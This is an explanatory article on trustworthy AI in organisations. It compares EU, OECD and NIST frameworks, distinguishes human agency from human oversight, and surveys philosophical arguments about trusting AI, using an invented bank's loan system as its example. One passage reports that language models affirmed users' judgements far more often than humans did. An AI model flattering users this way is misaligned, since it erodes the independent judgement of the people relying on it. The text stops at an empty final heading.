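# Trustworthy AI in organisations: how safety, transparency and human agency fit together

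## What does "trustworthy AI" mean for an organisation?

Trustworthy AI is the policy goal of making artificial intelligence meet stated requirements, such as safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. Governments and international bodies took up the term in the late 2010s, and it now appears in guidance for organisations that build or use AI systems. The requirements cover the software, the people who operate it and the rules those people follow.

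Safety means keeping the risk of harm from a system within a stated limit under the conditions in which it is used. Transparency means making information about a system and its use available to those who need it. Human agency is people's ability to make their own informed choices when they use AI or are affected by it. An organisation has to meet all three demands together, and they sometimes conflict.

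Suppose a bank uses AI to help decide on personal loans. When a customer applies, the system compares the application with records of past loans and recommends accepting or refusing it. A loan officer then makes the decision.

### The four roles

The software company that built the bank's system is the developer ("provider" in EU law). The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own services. The loan officer is the user, the person who works with the system's output. The applicant is the affected person, someone the system makes a decision or gives advice about. An affected person may never use the system. An organisation can hold two roles at once. For example, a bank that trains its own model and uses it in its services is both developer and deployer.

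The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, divides people up a little differently. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines "AI actors" as those who play an active part in a system's life, from planning and data collection to operation and retirement, and "stakeholders" as everyone whom a system involves or affects, directly or indirectly. The applicant is therefore a stakeholder but not an actor. Because the OECD places most duties on actors, the applicant, who has the most to lose from a bad recommendation from the system, depends on them to fulfil those duties.

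Developers and deployers can also judge the same system differently. A developer may be satisfied with good accuracy across the customers of many lenders. A bank using the system needs to know how it performs on the bank's own applicants, who may be younger or poorer than the average borrower.

### Three lists of requirements

The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 in response to growing ethical questions about the technology. As Smuha explained in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group's tasks were to write ethics guidelines and to recommend policies and investments. It published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

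The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the official page for that text, begins with three general conditions. AI should be lawful, meaning that it complies with all applicable laws. It should be ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values. And it should be robust, both technically and in its social environment. The group then named seven requirements:

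1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, AI supports their fundamental rights, and there are proper ways to oversee the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and there is a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, looks after the quality and integrity of its data, and allows only legitimate access.
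4. Transparency: the organisation can trace what the system did, explains decisions in a way that suits the listener, and tells people when they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, people with disabilities can use it, and the organisation involves those with a stake in it throughout its life.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: AI benefits all people, including future generations, and organisations consider its effects on society, the environment and other living beings.
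7. Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

For the bank, the fallback plan covers what loan officers do when the system is down. Redress means a refused applicant can complain to someone with the power to reopen the case.

Organisations tested a draft checklist for the seven requirements in the second half of 2019, and the group presented the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. It lets developers and deployers, such as the bank, assess themselves. This helps them find gaps, but it also makes a completed checklist weak evidence for anyone outside the organisation.

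The OECD adopted its Recommendation on 22 May 2019, about six weeks after the expert group had finished. It contains five principles:

- growth that includes everyone, along with sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, which takes in fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

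An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but countries that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to implement it. The OECD's motives for this one were partly economic. It described trustworthiness as a key factor in the spread of AI and wanted companies to compete on it.

The OECD has revised its AI Principles twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the principles apply to generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. It made broader changes in May 2024. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) compares the old and new wording and finds that "human agency and oversight" replaced "human determination". The OECD also added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.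 Finally, it moved risk management from the principle on safety to the one on accountability, which made it something an organisation answers for rather than a property of a sound system.

The American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards institute. Congress directed NIST in 2020 to produce guidance on AI risk, and the institute released NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023, for voluntary use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on the subject, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

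- valid and reliable, so that they do their intended job consistently
- safe
- secure against attack, and resilient when something unexpected happens
- accountable and transparent
- explainable (how the system reached an output) and interpretable (what the output means)
- protective of privacy
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, so a system that is valid for personal loans may be invalid for mortgages. NIST's definition of safety, taken from an international technical specification, is that a system should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A wrongly refused loan does not obviously endanger any of these. A bank using NIST's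 list would probably treat wrongful refusals as failures of validity or fairness, so it could report that its system was safe even if the system was turning away sound borrowers.

The table sets the three lists side by side.

| | EU expert group (2019) | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | NIST (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Guidelines, with a checklist for self-assessment | Recommendation, not legally binding | Voluntary framework |
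| Human agency and oversight | A requirement of its own | A safeguard within the principle on human rights and democratic values | Not among the characteristics |
| Safety | Together with technical robustness | Together with robustness and security | A characteristic of its own |
| Transparency | A requirement that includes explanation | Together with explainability | Together with accountability; explainability is separate |
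| Fairness | Together with diversity and non-discrimination | Within the principle on human rights and democratic values | A characteristic of its own |
| Privacy | Together with data governance | Within the principle on human rights and democratic values | A characteristic of its own |
| Accountability | A requirement that includes audit and redress | A principle that includes traceability and risk management | Together with transparency |
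| Society and environment | A requirement of its own | A principle that includes inclusive growth | Not among the characteristics |

The lists overlap heavily on safety, transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. They differ most on human agency and oversight. The EU's expert group made human agency and oversight a requirement, so a system that left people no informed choice would fall short even if it were accurate and secure. The OECD named it as one example of a safeguard organisations use to respect rights and values. NIST left it off its list of characteristics. Under validity, however, NIST noted that people may need to step in where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors, and under safety it mentioned the ability to shut down or change a system that departs from its expected behaviour.

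Those passages concern the loan officer who catches a mistake. NIST's chapter gives less attention to the applicant's own choices, covering them mainly under privacy, which it connects with human autonomy and people's ability to consent to disclosure. NIST does consider oversight important, but much of what it expects organisations to do is in the other half of the framework, under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). A bank that copied only the seven characteristics into its policy could therefore leave out human agency without noticing.

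### The revision of NIST's framework

NIST is revising the framework but still offers version 1.0 on its website. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the institute several tasks, including removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear how much this will change the characteristic "fair, with harmful bias managed", since a framework can address biased loan decisions without using any of those terms.

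The White House's instruction to NIST pulls the American text away from the OECD's. The OECD's 2024 revision added passages on misinformation, one of the topics the White House told NIST to remove. The United States is a member of the OECD, so an American bank with European customers may find that its government's guidance is diverging from an international standard the same government supports.

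The seven characteristics remain in use during the revision. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document, or profile, on generative AI. In April 2026 it announced another, for operators of critical infrastructure. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) wrote that the new profile would address the characteristics as the existing framework defines them.

US government terminology is also changing. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. Agencies have followed it unevenly, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, has the new heading but still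 lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. In recent US government documents, "superintelligence" can mean an ordinary loan-scoring program, whereas elsewhere it usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities.

### People, software and procedures together

All three lists cover more than software. NIST calls its characteristics "socio-technical", meaning they depend on social and organisational behaviour as well as data and algorithms. The EU's expert group included the social environment in its idea of robustness, and the OECD addressed its principles to people and organisations according to their roles.

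Suppose two banks buy the same loan system. At one, officers have half an hour for each application, can see which facts weighed most in the system's recommendation, and can override it if they record a reason. At the other, officers have three minutes, see only the recommendation, and must ask a manager before overriding it. The system makes the same errors at both banks, but the first has a fair chance of catching some of them before they affect an applicant. The developer's test results therefore cannot establish whether either bank's lending is trustworthy.

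An arrangement can also get worse while the program stays the same. NIST warns that the data a system depends on can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly. If interest rates rise sharply, for example, an income that was once enough to repay a loan may now be too low. A model trained on older loans will keep recommending that the bank approve these applicants until somebody there checks.

A US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), applies this thinking in a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. The framework suggests that banks classify a system's risk by its possible consequences, how much agency they give it and how much humans oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps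 staff with internal drafts. The framework is mainly for generative AI and AI agents, which take actions with software tools. A conventional scoring model, like the one at the invented bank, comes under the OCC's existing principles for managing models.

Thinking about the whole arrangement also makes it harder to treat the lists as boxes to tick. According to NIST, dealing with each characteristic separately will not make a system trustworthy, because organisations usually have to trade some off against others. For instance, a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. NIST also says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. The two statements are compatible if every characteristic must meet a minimum standard. The bank may accept a slightly less accurate model that its officers can understand, but no gain in accuracy would make up for a model that nobody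 there could question.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A system, or the organisation behind it, is trustworthy if it has the qualities that justify relying on it for a given purpose. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on someone or something. Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine or only the people behind it, but on either view, trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other.

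The invented bank has tested its system on applicants with steady salaries and found it more accurate than its loan officers. It has made few loans to self-employed people, and the system performs badly for them. If an officer accepts the system's recommendations for salaried applicants, her trust is deserved. If she accepts them just as readily for the self-employed, her trust is undeserved, and the bank will refuse people who would have repaid and lend to others who cannot repay. A colleague who sets those recommendations aside and reads the applicants' accounts himself shows deserved distrust. But if one notorious mistake leads him to ignore the system for salaried applicants too, his distrust is undeserved, because his own judgements are less accurate than the recommendations he ignores.

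The bank should therefore want its officers to trust the system as much as it deserves for each kind of case, not simply to trust it more. It can collect better data on self-employed borrowers until the system deserves more trust, or it can tell officers plainly where the system is weak. A campaign to persuade them that the system is accurate would raise their trust in every kind of case, including those where the system doesn't deserve it.

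Official texts tend to be written as if trust and trustworthiness rise together. NIST expects that managing the risks of AI will make systems more trustworthy and "in turn, cultivate public trust". That may happen, but members of the public rarely see a bank's test results, so they have to judge by other signs, such as its reputation or a friend's experience. NIST also wrote that transparency increases confidence in a system by helping people to understand it. This should hold for a good system, but honest information about a bad one ought to reduce confidence. A bank that judged its openness by customers' confidence would count that result as a failure.

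Reliance means acting on a system's output, and it does not require trust. A loan officer with forty applications to clear by the evening may follow recommendations that she doubts. The applicant has even less choice, because the bank decides whether to rely on the system. The applicant may have good reason to distrust it, but that distrust will not change the outcome unless she can question the decision or borrow from someone else.

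## How do human agency and human oversight differ from trustworthiness?

A loan applicant who can question a refusal, or borrow from another bank, has some control over what happens to her, which is part of human agency. She can have or lack that control regardless of the quality of the system that assessed her. Human oversight is the job the bank gives someone to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Trustworthiness is a standard for the whole arrangement of software, staff and procedures.

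The table compares the concepts by asking whose each one is, what it is for and what would show that it is missing.

| | Whose is it? | What is it for? | What would show that it is missing at the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | It belongs to the whole arrangement | Justifying reliance on the system for a given purpose | The system turns away many people who would have repaid, or nobody answers for its mistakes |
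| Human agency | It belongs to users and affected people | Letting people make informed choices of their own | Applicants do not know that a system assessed them, or cannot dispute the result |
| Human oversight | It belongs to the organisation, which assigns it to particular people | Reducing the risk of harm from the system | Nobody has the job, or the person who has it cannot change a decision |

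Human agency and oversight are on the EU expert group's list of requirements for trustworthy AI, so an organisation cannot meet the full list without them. But it can have both and still fall short on accuracy, privacy or fairness.

### Agency in the EU guidelines

The expert group's 2019 guidelines discuss agency and oversight separately. On agency, the group said users should be able to make informed, autonomous decisions about AI systems. They need enough knowledge to understand a system, tools to interact with it and, where possible, a way to assess or challenge it. The group wanted AI to help people make better choices in line with their own goals, and warned against systems that steer behaviour through manipulation, deception or other influences that are hard to notice. It also cited people's right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious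 effects on them.

Agency on this account requires both information and choice, and the bank can fail to provide either. An applicant who can appeal but doesn't know which fact counted against her lacks information. If the bank explains its decision fully but gives her nobody to appeal to, she lacks choice.

The guidelines refer mostly to "users", who at the bank are the loan officers. But the passage has to cover applicants too, because the right concerning automated decisions makes little sense unless it belongs to the person whose loan is being decided. The bank therefore can't meet the requirement just by training its officers well.

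### Oversight and its three forms

According to the guidelines, oversight helps to keep an AI system from undermining human autonomy or causing other harm. The group described three forms:

- Human in the loop: a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- Human on the loop: a person can intervene while developers design the system, and monitors it in operation.
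- Human in command: a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

The invented bank could have all three kinds of human oversight. The loan officer is in the loop, a credit manager who checks each day's refusals for anything unusual is on the loop, and the directors are in command when they decide not to use the system for mortgages.

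The group also set a rule that, other things being equal, the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. If the bank let the system approve small loans without an officer, it would have to test the system more thoroughly beforehand and set tighter rules for its use.

Human oversight is not a substitute for a trustworthy system. A bank that assigns an officer to every decision may be tempted to test its system less, expecting the officers to catch mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, rejects this reasoning in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because flawed systems often make subtle errors that even well-trained staff miss. It concludes that oversight should "complement, not compensate for, systemic weaknesses". A later EDPS checklist (2026) ties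 the amount of oversight to risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where a system is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, defines human oversight more exactly. It describes oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a bank cashier who happens to notice an odd refusal is not overseeing the system if the bank has neither given him that job nor trained him for it.

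Some writers on oversight use "agency" to mean the overseer's authority to override a system, which can cause confusion. In 2020 the UK's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The EDPS describes this as a lack of human agency, but the advisers lacked authority. Giving them a veto would not have settled the separate question of whether students could challenge their grades.

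### Is a person in the loop an overseer?

The expert group counted a person in the loop as a form of oversight. Baum and Laux (2026) disagree in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and on the loop if it would produce one anyway but she can stop or change it. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

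The officer at the invented bank is a gate, because nothing happens to an application until she acts. She would be a switch if the bank changed its procedure so that refusals went out automatically after a day unless she objected. She would be in the loop under the expert group's definition in both cases, since she could intervene in each decision.

Baum and Laux hold that an overseer's job is to change the course of a process when needed, and that this takes preparation and a real ability to intervene. An officer who must click "approve" on every recommendation, and does so without thinking, is not overseeing the decisions, even though none can go ahead without her. One person can be both a required step in the process and its overseer, but the officer would then be judging a process that she also has to keep moving. Where the bank cannot avoid this, Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent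 overseer at another level, or designing the system to show when the officer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, objects to fixed categories of this kind because the division of work between people and systems changes over time. Credit systems, for example, have moved from supporting human judgement to deciding standard applications alone. Engin proposes placing each arrangement on continuous scales of decision authority, process autonomy and accountability. Engin acknowledges that no long-term study has yet tested the framework, but the scales do capture gradual changes that the categories miss. If the bank's officers override the system a little less each year, authority shifts towards the software even though every job description stays the same.

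### Where the concepts come apart

Suppose a bank's loan officers can override any refusal by its AI system, but applicants cannot contest one. The bank has human oversight, but applicants have little agency, because correcting a wrong refusal depends on what an officer can see in the file. If the file contains an out-of-date salary, the officer has no reason to doubt the refusal, and the applicant, who knows the right figure, has no way to supply it.

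*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which examines AI systems that act for people, argues that those who did not delegate the task themselves need notice, a way to contest the result and an institution accountable for it, in addition to oversight. The applicant is in this position because the bank chose the system.

Agency can also exist without oversight. For example, the bank's app might offer customers several budgeting assistants from outside companies. The app describes each one clearly, and customers can switch between them or use none, but nobody monitors the assistants' advice. After an update, one assistant starts leaving overdraft fees out of its forecasts. Customers keep choosing it because of a description that is no longer accurate. They are still free to choose but no longer well informed, and someone monitoring the advice could have warned them.

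Even with both safeguards, few people would call the bank's lending trustworthy if its model were poor. Such a model might recommend refusing 200 of every 1,000 applicants who would repay a loan. If officers catch 80 of these mistakes and another 40 applicants appeal successfully, the bank still turns away 80 sound borrowers. The 40 who win their appeals also have to spend time getting loans they would have got at once with an accurate model.

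The EDPS gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect, and the providers relied on doctors to catch them. Many doctors lacked the time, tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

### Does oversight protect agency?

The expert group expected oversight to protect human autonomy, and it can when the overseer's job includes looking after people's choices. For example, an overseer might notice that the bank's system steers applicants towards larger loans than they asked for, and have that feature switched off. But overseers often have a narrower task. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes reducing risk as the main objective and mentions human autonomy only as another objective that one could choose. An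 overseer concerned only with unpaid loans could do that job well without asking whether applicants understood their options.

An overseer may even override what a user wants. Suppose a customer tells the bank's payment assistant to send €5,000 to an unfamiliar investment firm, and an employee who monitors these payments blocks the transfer as a suspected fraud. If the firm has deceived the customer, the block gives her a chance to make an informed choice. If she understands the risk and wants to take it, the block reduces harm but limits her agency. The employee could instead explain the suspicion and let her decide, though this would probably stop fewer frauds.

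Participants in the discussions behind *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) saw a similar tension. They thought that oversight could support agency through guidance, transparency and accountability, but that excessive monitoring or rigid rules could restrict it. They considered oversight necessary for sustaining human agency, but not sufficient. The budgeting assistants fit this view because customers could do without oversight only until an update made the information wrong.

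A more radical position is that people should often not intervene. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight because people who receive AI advice mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the advice less when it would help them most. Himmelreich concludes that decision makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the system.

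Research on how well overseers perform has given mixed results, so Himmelreich may be right about some kinds of decision. But the argument is about who decides more accurately, and it gives the bank no reason to deny applicants an explanation or an appeal. If anything, an appeal would matter more, because an officer who had promised to follow the system could not correct the out-of-date salary even if she knew about it.

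### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person oversees a system effectively if, and only if, she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention and a clear head.
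- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

They argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A bank therefore cannot fairly blame an officer for a harmful decision that it gave her no real power to change. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also notes that failures are often outside the human's control, and says the law should avoid making scapegoats of the people involved.

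Causal power has to be real, which rules out what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button or an override that everyone ignores. Employment offices in Poland came close to this between 2014 and 2019, when they used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. According to the EDPS, advisers had the authority to override the categories, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

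Time affects several of the conditions. An officer with three minutes per application may miss a mistake or spot it too late to act. If she sees the recommendation before the file, she may also pay more attention to facts that support it. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing her the system's output only after she has formed her own view, but this takes longer, and the bank may have bought the system to save time.

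An overseer's motivation to intervene is harder to design. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could have overridden the system. But according to the EDPS, many processed the notices without a proper review, under management targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

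Even a sensible rule can weaken an officer's motivation. A bank may ask officers to record a reason for every override, so that others can check their judgement. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who expects to have trouble justifying an override may let a wrong output stand. If the bank also asked for a reason when officers accept a recommendation, it would remove that imbalance but add paperwork. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds ideas from research on job design, such as making the work satisfying and helping overseers see their contribution as meaningful.

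Legal scholarship contains similar conditions. In a chapter on the EU AI Act's article on oversight, summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), Melanie Fink organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment.

These theories of what oversight requires leave open how much of each condition is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately kept their definition vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different kinds of knowledge and control. An organisation that adopts the four conditions still has to find out whether its overseers meet them. Overseers may also stop meeting them over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that working with AI agents erodes the awareness, judgement and skill that overseers need.

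### Dividing the work among several people

No single officer at the bank is likely to have all the information and power that oversight requires. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate the task from its oversight, and divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people review results across many cases and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. In the compliance layer, others enforce the law and the organisation's contracts.

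The bank's refusals of self-employed applicants show why it needs a systemic layer of oversight. Each refusal may look reasonable to the officer who handles it, because irregular income does make some loans riskier. Only an analyst who compares several months of decisions will see that the system refuses self-employed people far more often than their repayment record justifies. The analyst can have the model retrained, but usually too late to help the people already refused. The bank therefore needs officers to review individual decisions, analysts to look for patterns across them, and a way for officers to report their suspicions to the analysts.

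In each layer, overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor again to see what the intervention did. Monitoring fails if the relevant information is unavailable, or if the overseer misses or misreads it. Intervention fails if the overseer lacks the authority, skill or willingness to act, or if no available action would address the risk. A bank can use this breakdown to locate a problem more precisely. For example, more training will not help an officer whose screen never shows how uncertain a recommendation is.

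Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The exercise showed that the template can uncover weaknesses in an oversight plan, but it did not measure whether organisations that use the template cause less harm.

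### Oversight as a set of relationships

Most of these conditions concern an overseer and a system. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people. It draws on evidence from Pakarinen and Huising that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and financial trading grows out of social interaction. If so, an officer keeps renewing her expertise by discussing cases with colleagues, and a bank that has her work alone with the system may weaken her judgement even if the software stays the same.

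Banks considers three kinds of relationship important, the first of which is between colleagues. AI can damage these relationships by seeming certain, so that professionals see less reason to ask each other for advice. Banks also cites a finding that leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. That worry applies more to an officer who discusses a case with a chatbot than to one who reads a score. The second kind of relationship is between professionals and developers. Officers know which cases look wrong, while developers know what the model can and cannot take into account.

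The third is between professionals and the people affected by their decisions, where oversight and agency again overlap. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, includes respect for those people's dignity among the purposes of having a human in the loop. *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* proposes that oversight could be a form of contestation as well as supervision.

Banks's theory is inferred from research on expertise and would need testing in workplaces that use AI. But it does identify a source of information that a bank could easily overlook, which is what applicants know about their own lives that is not in the file. If a refused applicant can tell an officer that her salary has changed, she gains some control over the decision, and the officer learns of an error that monitoring inside the bank would not have revealed.

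## Can an AI system be trustworthy, or only the people behind it?

Some philosophers argue that only people, or perhaps organisations, can be trustworthy, and that "trustworthy AI" is therefore a category mistake. When a refused applicant tells a loan officer that her salary has changed, she is counting on the officer to want the right decision, which she cannot do with software because it does not want anything. If these philosophers are right, a bank that sets out to buy a trustworthy system may forget to ask whether the bank itself deserves trust.

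### Trust, reliance and betrayal

The objection starts from a distinction between trusting and relying. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), held that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards you. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier wrote, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. They were relying on his routine, which he did not keep for their sake.

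People often trust and rely on someone at the same time. A shopper can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him not to want her harmed. If she stops believing in his goodwill, she may still have to shop there, and so keep relying on him without trusting him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what that is.

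### The case against "trustworthy AI"

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, used this distinction against the EU's expert group, which had applied trustworthiness to AI technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. The argument has five steps:

1. To trust someone to do something, a person must be confident that they will do it, believe that they are able to, and be vulnerable if they don't.
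2. They must also be capable of betraying her, not just of disappointing her.
3. Only someone who can act out of goodwill, or who bears responsibility for keeping a commitment, can betray anyone.
4. AI systems feel no goodwill and bear no moral responsibility.
5. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, and what nobody can trust cannot be worthy of trust.

The bank's loan system could meet the conditions in step 1. Officers may be confident in it, it may be good at its job, and applicants are certainly vulnerable to it. Those conditions are enough for trust under some theories, which treat it as a prediction about how someone will behave. Ryan replies that these theories describe reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal penalties. His staff can predict his behaviour but would hardly call him trustworthy.

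*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) reached the same conclusion. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. A patient does trust the doctor who has treated his chronic illness for 15 years. She has an obligation to him and deserves blame if she neglects it. If an AI system makes a wrong diagnosis and a patient dies, people will look to blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley proposed the term "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

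Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, more bluntly called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in a 2019 article, part of which is reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He added that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. A bank could, for example, use a very accurate model to find the customers least likely to notice a bad deal.

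Ryan's main practical worry is that calling a machine trustworthy shifts responsibility away from people. If a software fault causes a self-driving car to crash, the car's maker should not escape blame by pointing to the car's independence. Likewise, a bank should not simply tell a loan applicant that "the system got it wrong", because the bank chose the system and decided how to use it. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, which does specific tasks. Today's general-purpose models can do far more, but that alone would not give them goodwill or make them answerable for their conduct.

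### Does ordinary language settle it?

Step 3 is open to dispute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people seem to trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Goodwill may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthiness. This weakens the argument from feelings but not the argument from responsibility, because a stranger can owe people decent treatment and they can blame him if he doesn't provide it.

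In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) defend calling AI trustworthy by starting from how people talk. Drivers say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one. Anyone who rules this out has to explain why so many people are mistaken. On their theory, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. Machines have something comparable to obligations because they have functions, and anything with a function can work as it should or fail to. A heart, for instance, should pump blood by beating at a certain rate. *Beyond the algorithm* notes that, in this theory, goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but isn't required for it.

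Kelp and Simion also question the betrayal test, using an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day, others may come to predict it. But he doesn't owe them lunch, so he wouldn't betray them by arriving without any. The example suggests that trusting someone involves expecting something *of* them, while relying on them only involves expecting that they will do it. If a system's function allows people to expect things of it, they can trust it.

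The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup object that YouTube's recommender system could fulfil its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing the spread of conspiracy theories. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't help an affected person much. A loan system might be trustworthy at maximising the bank's profit, but an applicant would still need to know whether that purpose is compatible with her interests.

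Much of this dispute is about words. Kelp and Simion could call a well-tested loan system trustworthy, while Hatherley would call it reliable. The bank cannot pass the blame to its software under either usage.

### Trusting the makers

Another reply is that trust in a technology is really trust in people. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) surveys several versions of this view. Someone who crosses a bridge, for example, trusts the people who built and maintain it. Ryan accepts this kind of trust, and says that eBay's users can trust the company to protect them from fraud but merely rely on its website and algorithms.

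The philosopher Fei Song applies the idea to whole networks, arguing that people should trust a network if its human members are trustworthy and its machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine works. At the invented bank, for example, the developer and the officers could all act in good faith while the bank goes on refusing sound self-employed applicants. An applicant who judged the bank by the good character of its staff would be misled.

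Rieder, Simon and Wong, whose work Freiman summarises, set conditions for trustworthy AI that apply to both the system and the people behind it. The system must be reliable, and someone must monitor its limits. It must take account of the interests of those who trust it, especially the most vulnerable. The people behind it must also disclose how it works and what its goals are, including their own financial interests.

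### Ability, goodwill and integrity

Management research offers a way to judge the organisation itself. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They proposed that people judge a party's trustworthiness by three qualities:

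- Ability: it has the skills for the job. The bank could show how accurate its decisions are for its own applicants.
- Goodwill, which they called "benevolence": it wants to do good to the person who trusts it, apart from any profit. The bank might tell an applicant that a smaller loan would suit her better, although it would earn less.
- Integrity: it keeps to principles that the person finds acceptable. The bank reopens wrongful refusals as it promised, even when this is expensive.

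Testing the software provides evidence only about ability. Goodwill is the hardest quality to demonstrate, because a bank that treats its customers well may be protecting its profits. As with Baier's shopkeeper, goodwill and self-interest can both be present, and outsiders learn most from cases where they conflict. Integrity is easier to check, since outsiders can compare the bank's promises with its records. It is also more realistic to expect integrity than goodwill from a company with thousands of customers it has never met.

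The model describes how people come to trust, so it concerns their perceptions. A bank could seem capable, well-meaning and honest to its customers without being any of those things.

### Ethics as public relations

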